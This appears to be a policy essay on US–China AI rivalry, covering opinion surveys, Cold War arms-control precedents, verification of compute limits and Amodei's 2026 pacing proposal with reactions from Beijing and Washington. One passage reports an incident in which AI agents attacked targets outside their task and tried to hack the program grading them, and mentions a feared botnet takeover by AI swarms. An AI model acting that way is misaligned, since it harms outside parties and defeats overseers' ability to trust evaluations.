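Everyone first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and each of the other groups read one further message. The full texts are in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*:

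- The nationalist message said that some military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might deploy military AI that they could not understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
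- The common-humanity message gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or, if people managed it properly, a force for good.

Participants then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should "invest more in AI military capabilities" to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of the race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

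The averages below run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and leave out people who didn't know.

| Message | People | Invest: agree | Invest: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

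Zhang and Dafoe found that the messages had little effect, except that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure seems to describe the average score, because the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. By a rough calculation from the published answers, the average score fell by 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.35. The experiment included six such comparisons, so one result of this size could well be due to chance. The common-humanity message, which contained the same warning, had almost no effect on support for military investment.

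The nationalist message was meant to raise support for military investment but did not. It may have slightly reduced support for cooperation, which averaged 0.11 points lower than in the control group. The interval runs from a fall of about 0.27 to a rise of 0.05, so the message may also have had no effect on support for cooperation.

The study provides less evidence about the value-based argument than it might appear to. Its nationalist message gave no reason to prefer American leadership except staying ahead, and did not mention democracy or the CCP. Because the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment can't show the effect of the race story. It also measured reactions to a single reading of one short text, whereas Americans have now heard the argument for years.

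### Later surveys in the United States and China

A brief search of preprints found no later experiment in either country that compared national, democratic and shared-danger messages about the AI race, though one may exist. A useful experiment would include a control group that read nothing about a race. It would also ask separately about incident warnings, shared testing and verified limits, since someone might support warnings but reject limits.

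*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This is mildly encouraging for cooperation, because neither the Chinese nor the American government would have to impose safety rules on a public that opposed them. The study also included an experiment, but it varied the features of proposed rules rather than the arguments for them.

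*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about military uses of AI. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that fear causes support. But people such as Amodei hope that convincing evidence of danger would bring the two countries together, and the finding is a reason for caution because frightened voters might ask for stronger AI weapons instead of an agreement.

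Such evidence may also have less effect in China if people there already worry less about AI. In the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, students ranked AI that escapes human control last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. In the same survey, 31% said the government should regulate AI and only 6% said it should not. Students at top universities are not typical of the Chinese public, and in China it is safer to support government regulation than to oppose it.

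### Wanting to lead and wanting to cooperate

Someone who wants America to win the AI race may also want it to cooperate with China, so polls about the race can easily mislead. In the 2018 experiment, support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that the answers were exact opposites. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows a slightly stronger negative correlation, −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk message. That message may have led a few more people to see a conflict between the two policies.

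Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for the US to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 3,488 adults how important it was "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI. Of these, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30. Pew did not ask why leadership mattered, or about cooperation, so its figures can't measure support for the value-based argument or opposition to working with Beijing.

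The same survey found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Most expert estimates put the United States ahead. Voters who believe China is ahead may understand a call to protect the American lead as a call to catch up, and may think a safety agreement would leave the United States permanently behind.

However, a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI regulation even when told that this might give China the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Accepting that risk is easier in a poll than in an election, after months of advertising about China. Still, the survey gives legislators some reason to doubt that voters would punish them for stricter rules.

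People's behaviour also suggests that Americans can want their country to lead in AI and still use Chinese apps. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults report using TikTok.

### Whom other countries trust

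Advocates of the value-based argument say American leadership would be better for the world, so opinion outside the United States matters too. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and gives the figure for the median country.

| | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
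| China | 27% | 60% |

The comparison between the United States and China gives the value-based argument some support, but the American figures also count against it, because in the typical country more people distrust the United States on this than trust it. The EU's lead comes only partly from Europeans trusting themselves, since the median share who trusted it was still 48% outside the EU.

Trusting a government to regulate effectively differs from approving of its political system. A person might think the United States is freer than China and still expect it to regulate its own companies badly. The EU has the strictest AI law of the three and is well behind both countries in building frontier AI. People abroad evidently don't think a government has to lead in AI to be trusted to regulate it, though the transmission premise suggests they would.

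## US–Soviet arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union condemned each other's political systems for more than 40 years, and during that time they signed a series of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons. Five episodes from that rivalry help test whether hostility over values prevents safety cooperation and whether, as Anthropic claims for AI, a large lead makes cooperation easier.

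| Episode | Who was ahead | Public language | What could be checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | US, with a monopoly | Growing colder | Nearly everything, by inspectors | Soviet Union refused |
| Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | US, by a wide margin | Hostile, with some softening | Tests above ground, from a distance | Held |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly equal | Mild | Launchers and large radars, by satellite | Mostly held; one serious Soviet violation |
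| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear; the US had ended its programme | Mild | Almost nothing | Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union, in this class of missile | Very hostile in 1983, friendly by 1987 | Missiles and factories, by inspectors | Held for decades, until a Russian violation |

### An offer from a monopoly

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to a new United Nations commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the delegates to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

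Moscow instead wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, with controls to follow. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him during the war.

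The refusal fits the earlier model of when a follower accepts a freeze, because Stalin had good reason to expect to catch up. His spies had sent him a detailed description of the American bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had predicted that the American lead would last three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

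### A crisis and two modest agreements

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to send, translate and decode. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States then had roughly six or seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. President Kennedy kept condemning communism while he negotiated. In the June speech that announced the test-ban talks, he called it "profoundly repugnant as a negation of personal freedom and dignity", but added that no system was so evil that its people lacked virtue. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Sixteen days later, in West Berlin, he mocked people who thought the West could work with the Communists.

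Both governments had wanted to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to tell from small earthquakes without visiting the site. Washington asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three at most. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside. Both countries complied, except that some underground explosions leaked radioactive debris across borders. The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race, because both countries moved their tests underground and tested more often.

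### Counting launchers from space

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the SALT I interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had more launchers by then, while the United States had more warheads. In a statement of principles signed the same week, the two leaders declared that "differences in ideology and in the social systems" were no obstacle to normal relations. The Chinese government now says something similar about AI.

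Neither agreement included inspections. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators limited only launchers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Both then put more warheads on each missile. Drexel, who sees arms control as a source of influence, counts the outcome as an American success because limits on quantity let the United States compete on quality more cheaply.

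In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation six years later. The United States left the treaty openly in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

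Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian agency called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

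The worst breach in the five episodes began when relations were unusually good, while the test ban held even though it was signed within a year of a near-war. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these, the ability to verify compliance was a better predictor of it than the tone of public language.

### From "evil empire" to inspectors

In March 1983, Reagan urged clergymen not to support a freeze on nuclear weapons, calling the Soviet Union "an evil empire" and "the focus of evil in the modern world" (Reagan 1983, *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the National Association of Evangelicals*). At about the same time, he was holding arms talks with Moscow and calling for a "constructive relationship" with it.

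The talks covered intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory in minutes. The Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of new SS-20s, and the United States had nothing comparable in Europe until November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out when the first American missiles arrived, and arms talks did not resume until early 1985.

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The preamble to the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987) refers to the "devastating consequences for all mankind" of nuclear war and mentions neither side's political system. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Atomic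 Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that 846 were American and 1,846 Soviet, and lists five types of on-site inspection. Each side could also station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) describes American and Soviet team leaders signing the report together when the last of 654 SS-20s had been destroyed.

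The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the known violation came later. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, according to the US Department of Defense.

Reagan's hostility may even have helped him get the treaty accepted. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that voters trust a hawk who recommends an agreement because they know he did not originally want one. A leader who faces no real elections needs that trust less, so a dove can make peace more easily in an autocracy than in a democracy. Goldfien finds this pattern in the end of the Cold War and in the 1970s peace between Egypt and Israel.

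If he is right, an American president known for condemning the CCP might find it easier to win two-thirds of the Senate for an AI treaty. But both of his cases were successes, so we can't use them to judge how often harsh language ruins a negotiation. His theory also requires a dove on the other side, and Xi Jinping has given little sign of being another Gorbachev.

### What the American lead contributed

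Among these cases, the Soviet Union refused only the Baruch Plan, in 1946, when the American lead was greatest. The superpowers limited their long-range missiles when they were about equal, and made the deepest cuts in a class of weapon where the Soviet Union had been ahead. This counts against the idea that a large lead makes cooperation easier, though not decisively, because the Baruch Plan required far more of Moscow than a hotline did, and Stalin was a much less willing partner than Gorbachev. The two sides did reach agreement in 1963, when America had a wide lead, but fear after the Cuban crisis probably explains that better. This supports Amodei's other hope, that convincing evidence of danger could change both governments' minds.

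The case for leverage is stronger. Zakheim, in *Winning the Cold War*, argues that Reagan understood he could not get reductions unless the United States deployed the MX, a new long-range missile. The INF talks, which covered intermediate-range missiles, fit this account fairly well. Moscow rejected Reagan's offer to ban these missiles when the United States had none in Europe, and accepted a ban after the United States had deployed some there. Nixon also had leverage in 1972 because he could trade away a missile-defence programme.

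In both cases, though, the Americans reached agreement by offering to give up what they had built. Anthropic's 2028 paper makes no such offer on chip controls. The INF deployment also gave the United States a matching force rather than a lead, and it interrupted talks for more than a year. A break that long would matter more with AI, because the models would be much more capable by the time talks resumed.

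### Whether autocracies keep agreements

Many Americans would object that a one-party state will cheat. Political scientists have tested a broader version of this claim. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used game theory to predict that two democracies, or two autocracies, would cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. Data on states' behaviour towards each other during the Cold War supported the prediction. If that pattern still holds, the United States and China will cooperate less readily than two states of the same type. But Leeds studied how readily states cooperate, not whether they keep their promises.

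Later researchers distinguished between types of autocracy. In a 2014 article, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez used event data from after the Cold War and found that single-party states cooperated more readily than military or personal dictatorships. They suggested that leaders of single-party states answer to other party members and find it harder to reverse policy suddenly.

Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, analysed treaty signing and compliance together, which matters because a state may sign only the treaties it already intends to keep. Regimes in which a single boss dominates a ruling party were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differed little from democracies. All types of government were also less likely to comply when their partner was such a boss-led regime.

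*When Do Dictators Comply with International Security Treaties?* (Tokhi, 2014) examined treaties on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Autocracies whose rulers had faced institutional limits for at least 35 years had a predicted 70% chance of complying. For regimes with few such limits, the figure was 46% for the chemical and biological conventions, and the gap was larger for nuclear weapons. Compliance was also better where groups that depended on foreign trade had political influence. Tokhi's example is Iran, which mostly followed nuclear rules from late 2003 to 2005, when factions that favoured trade led its nuclear policy, and complied less after hardliners took over.

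These results give Americans more reason to worry about one man's control of the party than about one-party rule. China removed the presidential term limit in 2018, and many scholars think Xi has weakened the collective leadership he inherited. If so, China has moved towards the type of government that Chyzh found least reliable. Strong trading interests are a reason to expect China to be more reliable, though Xi can override them more easily than his predecessors could.

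A serious weakness of the findings is that researchers can count only the violations they know about. Brezhnev shared power with other party leaders, so this research would have predicted fairly good behaviour from his government. But his government secretly broke the biological weapons ban, and until that came out, it would have appeared to comply. Autocracies can hide violations more easily, so the data may make them look more compliant than they are.

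Democracies often abandon agreements by leaving them openly, as the United States did in 2002 and 2019. Stockholm University's *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Cooperation (DEMCOOP)* calls the link between democracy and cooperation one of the most consistent findings in the field, but adds that several democracies have recently withdrawn support from international organisations while autocracies have increased theirs. An open departure at least warns the other side, but China would still have to consider whether the next American president might withdraw from an AI agreement.

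### Counting chips instead of missiles

An AI agreement would need verification, as the INF Treaty did. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it being cut up, but they could not rule out hidden copies by watching a developer delete a model. Most proposals therefore try to limit training, which needs large numbers of specialised chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues follow nuclear inspectors in asking whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. They describe six largely independent ways to check declarations, from security features inside chips to protection for whistleblowers, but warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the technology.

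The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP). At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to chips. According to the draft, this is practical because AI chips are expensive and frontier AI needs thousands of them.

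In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals and asked which part would fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They think inspectors could monitor declared data centres, since the power can be cut as a last resort. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, because one company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, three make the necessary memory, and TSMC produces almost all the advanced chips. The weak point is finding undeclared data centres.

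Satellites can reliably spot a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit) because its cooling towers are far too large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones.

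The limit on training determines how much this matters. The rough times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed.

| Hidden H100s | Can outsiders find them if nobody hides the site? | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hardly ever | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty | 4 weeks | 80 years |
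| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 10 months |

Two of the eight proposals set their ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Breaking that ban within a year would take roughly 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. With the stricter ban, 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building would be enough. A government that trusts its rival less will want a stricter limit, which is much harder to verify.

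Better algorithms will make the looser limit less useful over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls as fast as Amodei thinks training costs do, about fourfold a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>24</sup> in about five years, less than the six years the INF negotiations took. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms, but satellites can't detect that research.

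Deliberate concealment makes all this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% to particular data centres. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do much better. Even so, around a million chips may remain unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

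Export controls could weaken verification in the long run. Chip tracking works because a few companies, none of them Chinese, dominate the supply. If the controls push China into building its own supply chain, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories too. Agreed export limits on third countries have a similar weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, considers them difficult to sustain if a member later decides to break the agreement. It also looks at chips that could run models but not train them, though it finds that developers could probably adapt many of today's specialised chips for training.

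### Private companies and fast followers

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they negotiated over, whereas private companies own most frontier AI and use the same data centres to serve ordinary customers, so inspectors could be exposed to trade secrets. This need not prevent an agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants, and companies can shield unrelated equipment from view. But in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared for commercial secrets and doubted that inspections would catch cheating.

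AI is also more like biology than missiles in that a small team can do harmful work in an ordinary building, and the same work often has a legitimate purpose. An agreement between two governments also does not bind anyone else. France and China refused to sign the test ban in 1963, and China tested bombs in the atmosphere until 1980. Testing a bomb required a national programme, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model within hours of its release.

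### Accidents without an enemy

Most Cold War agreements addressed the danger that a rival would decide to attack. A loss of control of AI might involve no hostile decision, which should make cooperation easier, and there are precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1962 a Pentagon official described American locks on nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy them. Sharing a safety method like this requires little trust, because the method helps even if the rival lies about everything else.

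Governments can still withhold a warning out of shame or secrecy. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments including the Soviet one adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An honest warning about Sverdlovsk would also have meant admitting that the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty. The US–China channel for AI incidents could run into the same problem if reporting an accident also exposed a forbidden project or gave the other side grounds for new sanctions. Both governments would have more reason to use the channel if each promised not to punish the other for what it reported.

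## The September 2026 pacing proposal and the US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed while Biden was in office. But when he and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning otherwise, so the promise probably required little of them. Outsiders also cannot check whether they keep it.

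Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic published its 2028 paper in the middle of that visit (The Decoder, 2026).

| Date | Meeting | What the two sides agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Nothing in writing |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | To hold talks on AI |
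| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A dialogue, and a channel for serious incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | By the American account, humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI |

### A call for pacing from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to IFP, an American think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Such research uses AI to build better AI, and could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter called for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

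Fortune also gave the usual objection that a pause would hand China an advantage. Common rules for American companies would not address that objection, so a slowdown of any length would need Chinese participation. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI responded that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. By September, Amodei had decided that it was time to do so.

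### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but he gave no calculation to support this.

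By pacing he means taking enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use the extra time to study such behaviour.

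His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
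3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the coordination with China would have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which Amodei cites the SALT agreements as a model. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one serving customers.

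Amodei combined this offer with pressure, repeating much of what Anthropic had asked of Washington in its 2028 paper. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access. He also wanted protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

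He also said that democracies should not slow down on their own by more than the lead the United States holds over authoritarian regimes. In *AI slow down* (2026), Kumari likewise reports that he sees the American lead as a limit on pacing within democratic countries.

### How a lead both permits and limits a slowdown

Suppose that American developers would reach some dangerous level of capability *L* months before Chinese ones. If safety work delays the Americans by *D* months, they still get there first as long as

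*D* < *L* + *C*

where *C* is the number of months by which China is delayed too. The value-based argument is concerned with who gets there first, so it has no objection to a delay that leaves the order unchanged. It even supplies a reason for one, because a democracy that loses control of its AI can't use it to protect anyone's freedom. But once *D* passes the limit, the CCP would get there first, which Amodei considers a grave danger.

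The formula shows a gap in Amodei's plan. He writes that an extra "year or two" of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. With a lead of six to nine months and no delay in China, the United States could not wait that long without falling behind. It would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would allow a delay of at least a year. But with today's lead, a Chinese agreement to wait a year would allow a delay of up to 18 to 21 months, so cooperation could provide about as much time as the controls, if China kept its word.

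This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their current pace while Americans slowed down. They might slow down too, because some of them learn from American models through distillation and would have less to copy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does if it is judged by how far China could push the frontier by itself. If he is right, the United States could slow down for longer than the usual estimates of its lead suggest.

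The limit also depends on how much worse a China-led future would be than an American-led one. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, not racing was the better choice if a China-led future was worth 80% as much as an American-led one, but slightly the worse choice if it was worth 60%. Someone who thinks a China-led future would be only moderately worse should therefore be willing to risk some of the lead for enough extra safety. A strict limit makes sense only for someone who thinks it would be much worse.

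Amodei's argument for the limit depends mostly on values, although an interest-based argument could produce a similar one, because no government likes to be overtaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which would not rule out a British or Japanese lead. But the September essay also promised to protect "the United States' lead in AI", so national interest plays some part.

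China could hardly adopt the same rule for itself. It has no lead, so the rule would not allow it to slow down unless the United States did too. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap would stay the same and Amodei's limit would never be reached, however long the slowdown lasted, but China would also remain in second place.

Amodei's November essay left his position on a pause unclear. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although a full pause is the highest level of coordination in his September plan. Mowshowitz takes the November remark to be about an American pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of his objection is about China. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, which would be reasons against a pause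 even if China fully complied.

### Replies from Beijing

Global Times replied first, on 13 September, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China (quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. He rejected Amodei's account of China but said that all parties should work together on AI.

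It is less certain that the commerce ministry was answering Amodei. Stan reports that the ministry described his essay as "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI". According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the ministry was instead responding to an advisory in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. The ministry called those accusations groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly. If Stan is right, a Chinese ministry treated an executive's essay as evidence of American government policy.

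Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, whose comments Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. A state newspaper chose these researchers, so their comments don't show what Chinese experts in general think.

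Still, Xiang's complaint is accurate, and an analyst outside China made a similar one. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei could answer that each policy is a hedge in case the other fails. If China cooperates, the controls matter less, and if it doesn't, they provide more time. That plan is coherent for Washington, but like the 2028 paper, it gives Beijing little reason to cooperate.

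China's security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed fears much like Amodei's. In an essay published the day after Amodei's and quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, he warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". He had American systems in mind, and said that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking. Anthropic warned of the same ability in Chinese hands in its 2028 paper. Each side fears that the other will use AI against its political system as well as its computers, and this fear is harder to turn into cooperation than a shared fear of accidents.

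### Replies in the United States

Trump objected to the slowdown itself. He said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 14 September he called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. But Beijing rejected the chip controls, so neither government supported the whole plan.

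Trump argued from interests and talked about winning without mentioning democracy. The New Indian Express applies the game-theory model by Roussel and colleagues to such remarks and to Bessent's statement that if China led in AI "nothing else would matter". In the model, the more the winner gains, the less room there is for an agreement. So talk of a winner-takes-all race can hurt cooperation as much as warnings about authoritarianism, even if the speaker doesn't mention values.

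The columnist also thinks Amodei's essay describes the case where the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. He says that in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. But the model also includes the capability gap, so chip controls that widened the gap could matter too. His better point is that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, although shared data is more likely to make Chinese officials worry about the same dangers.

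Other critics questioned Amodei's premises or his position. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. These are good questions for anyone who wants to set a limit in months, because a lead in writing software may not be a lead in weapons.

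In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept everyone in the same position would have preserved Anthropic's lead over OpenAI as well as America's lead over China. Amodei partly answered this in November by asking for legislation, including mandatory audits and limits on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

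### The Washington agreement

Less than two weeks after the essay, Xi visited Washington for three days, and he and Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for serious incidents. The next round of talks was due by November. China included the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point consensus, along with an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

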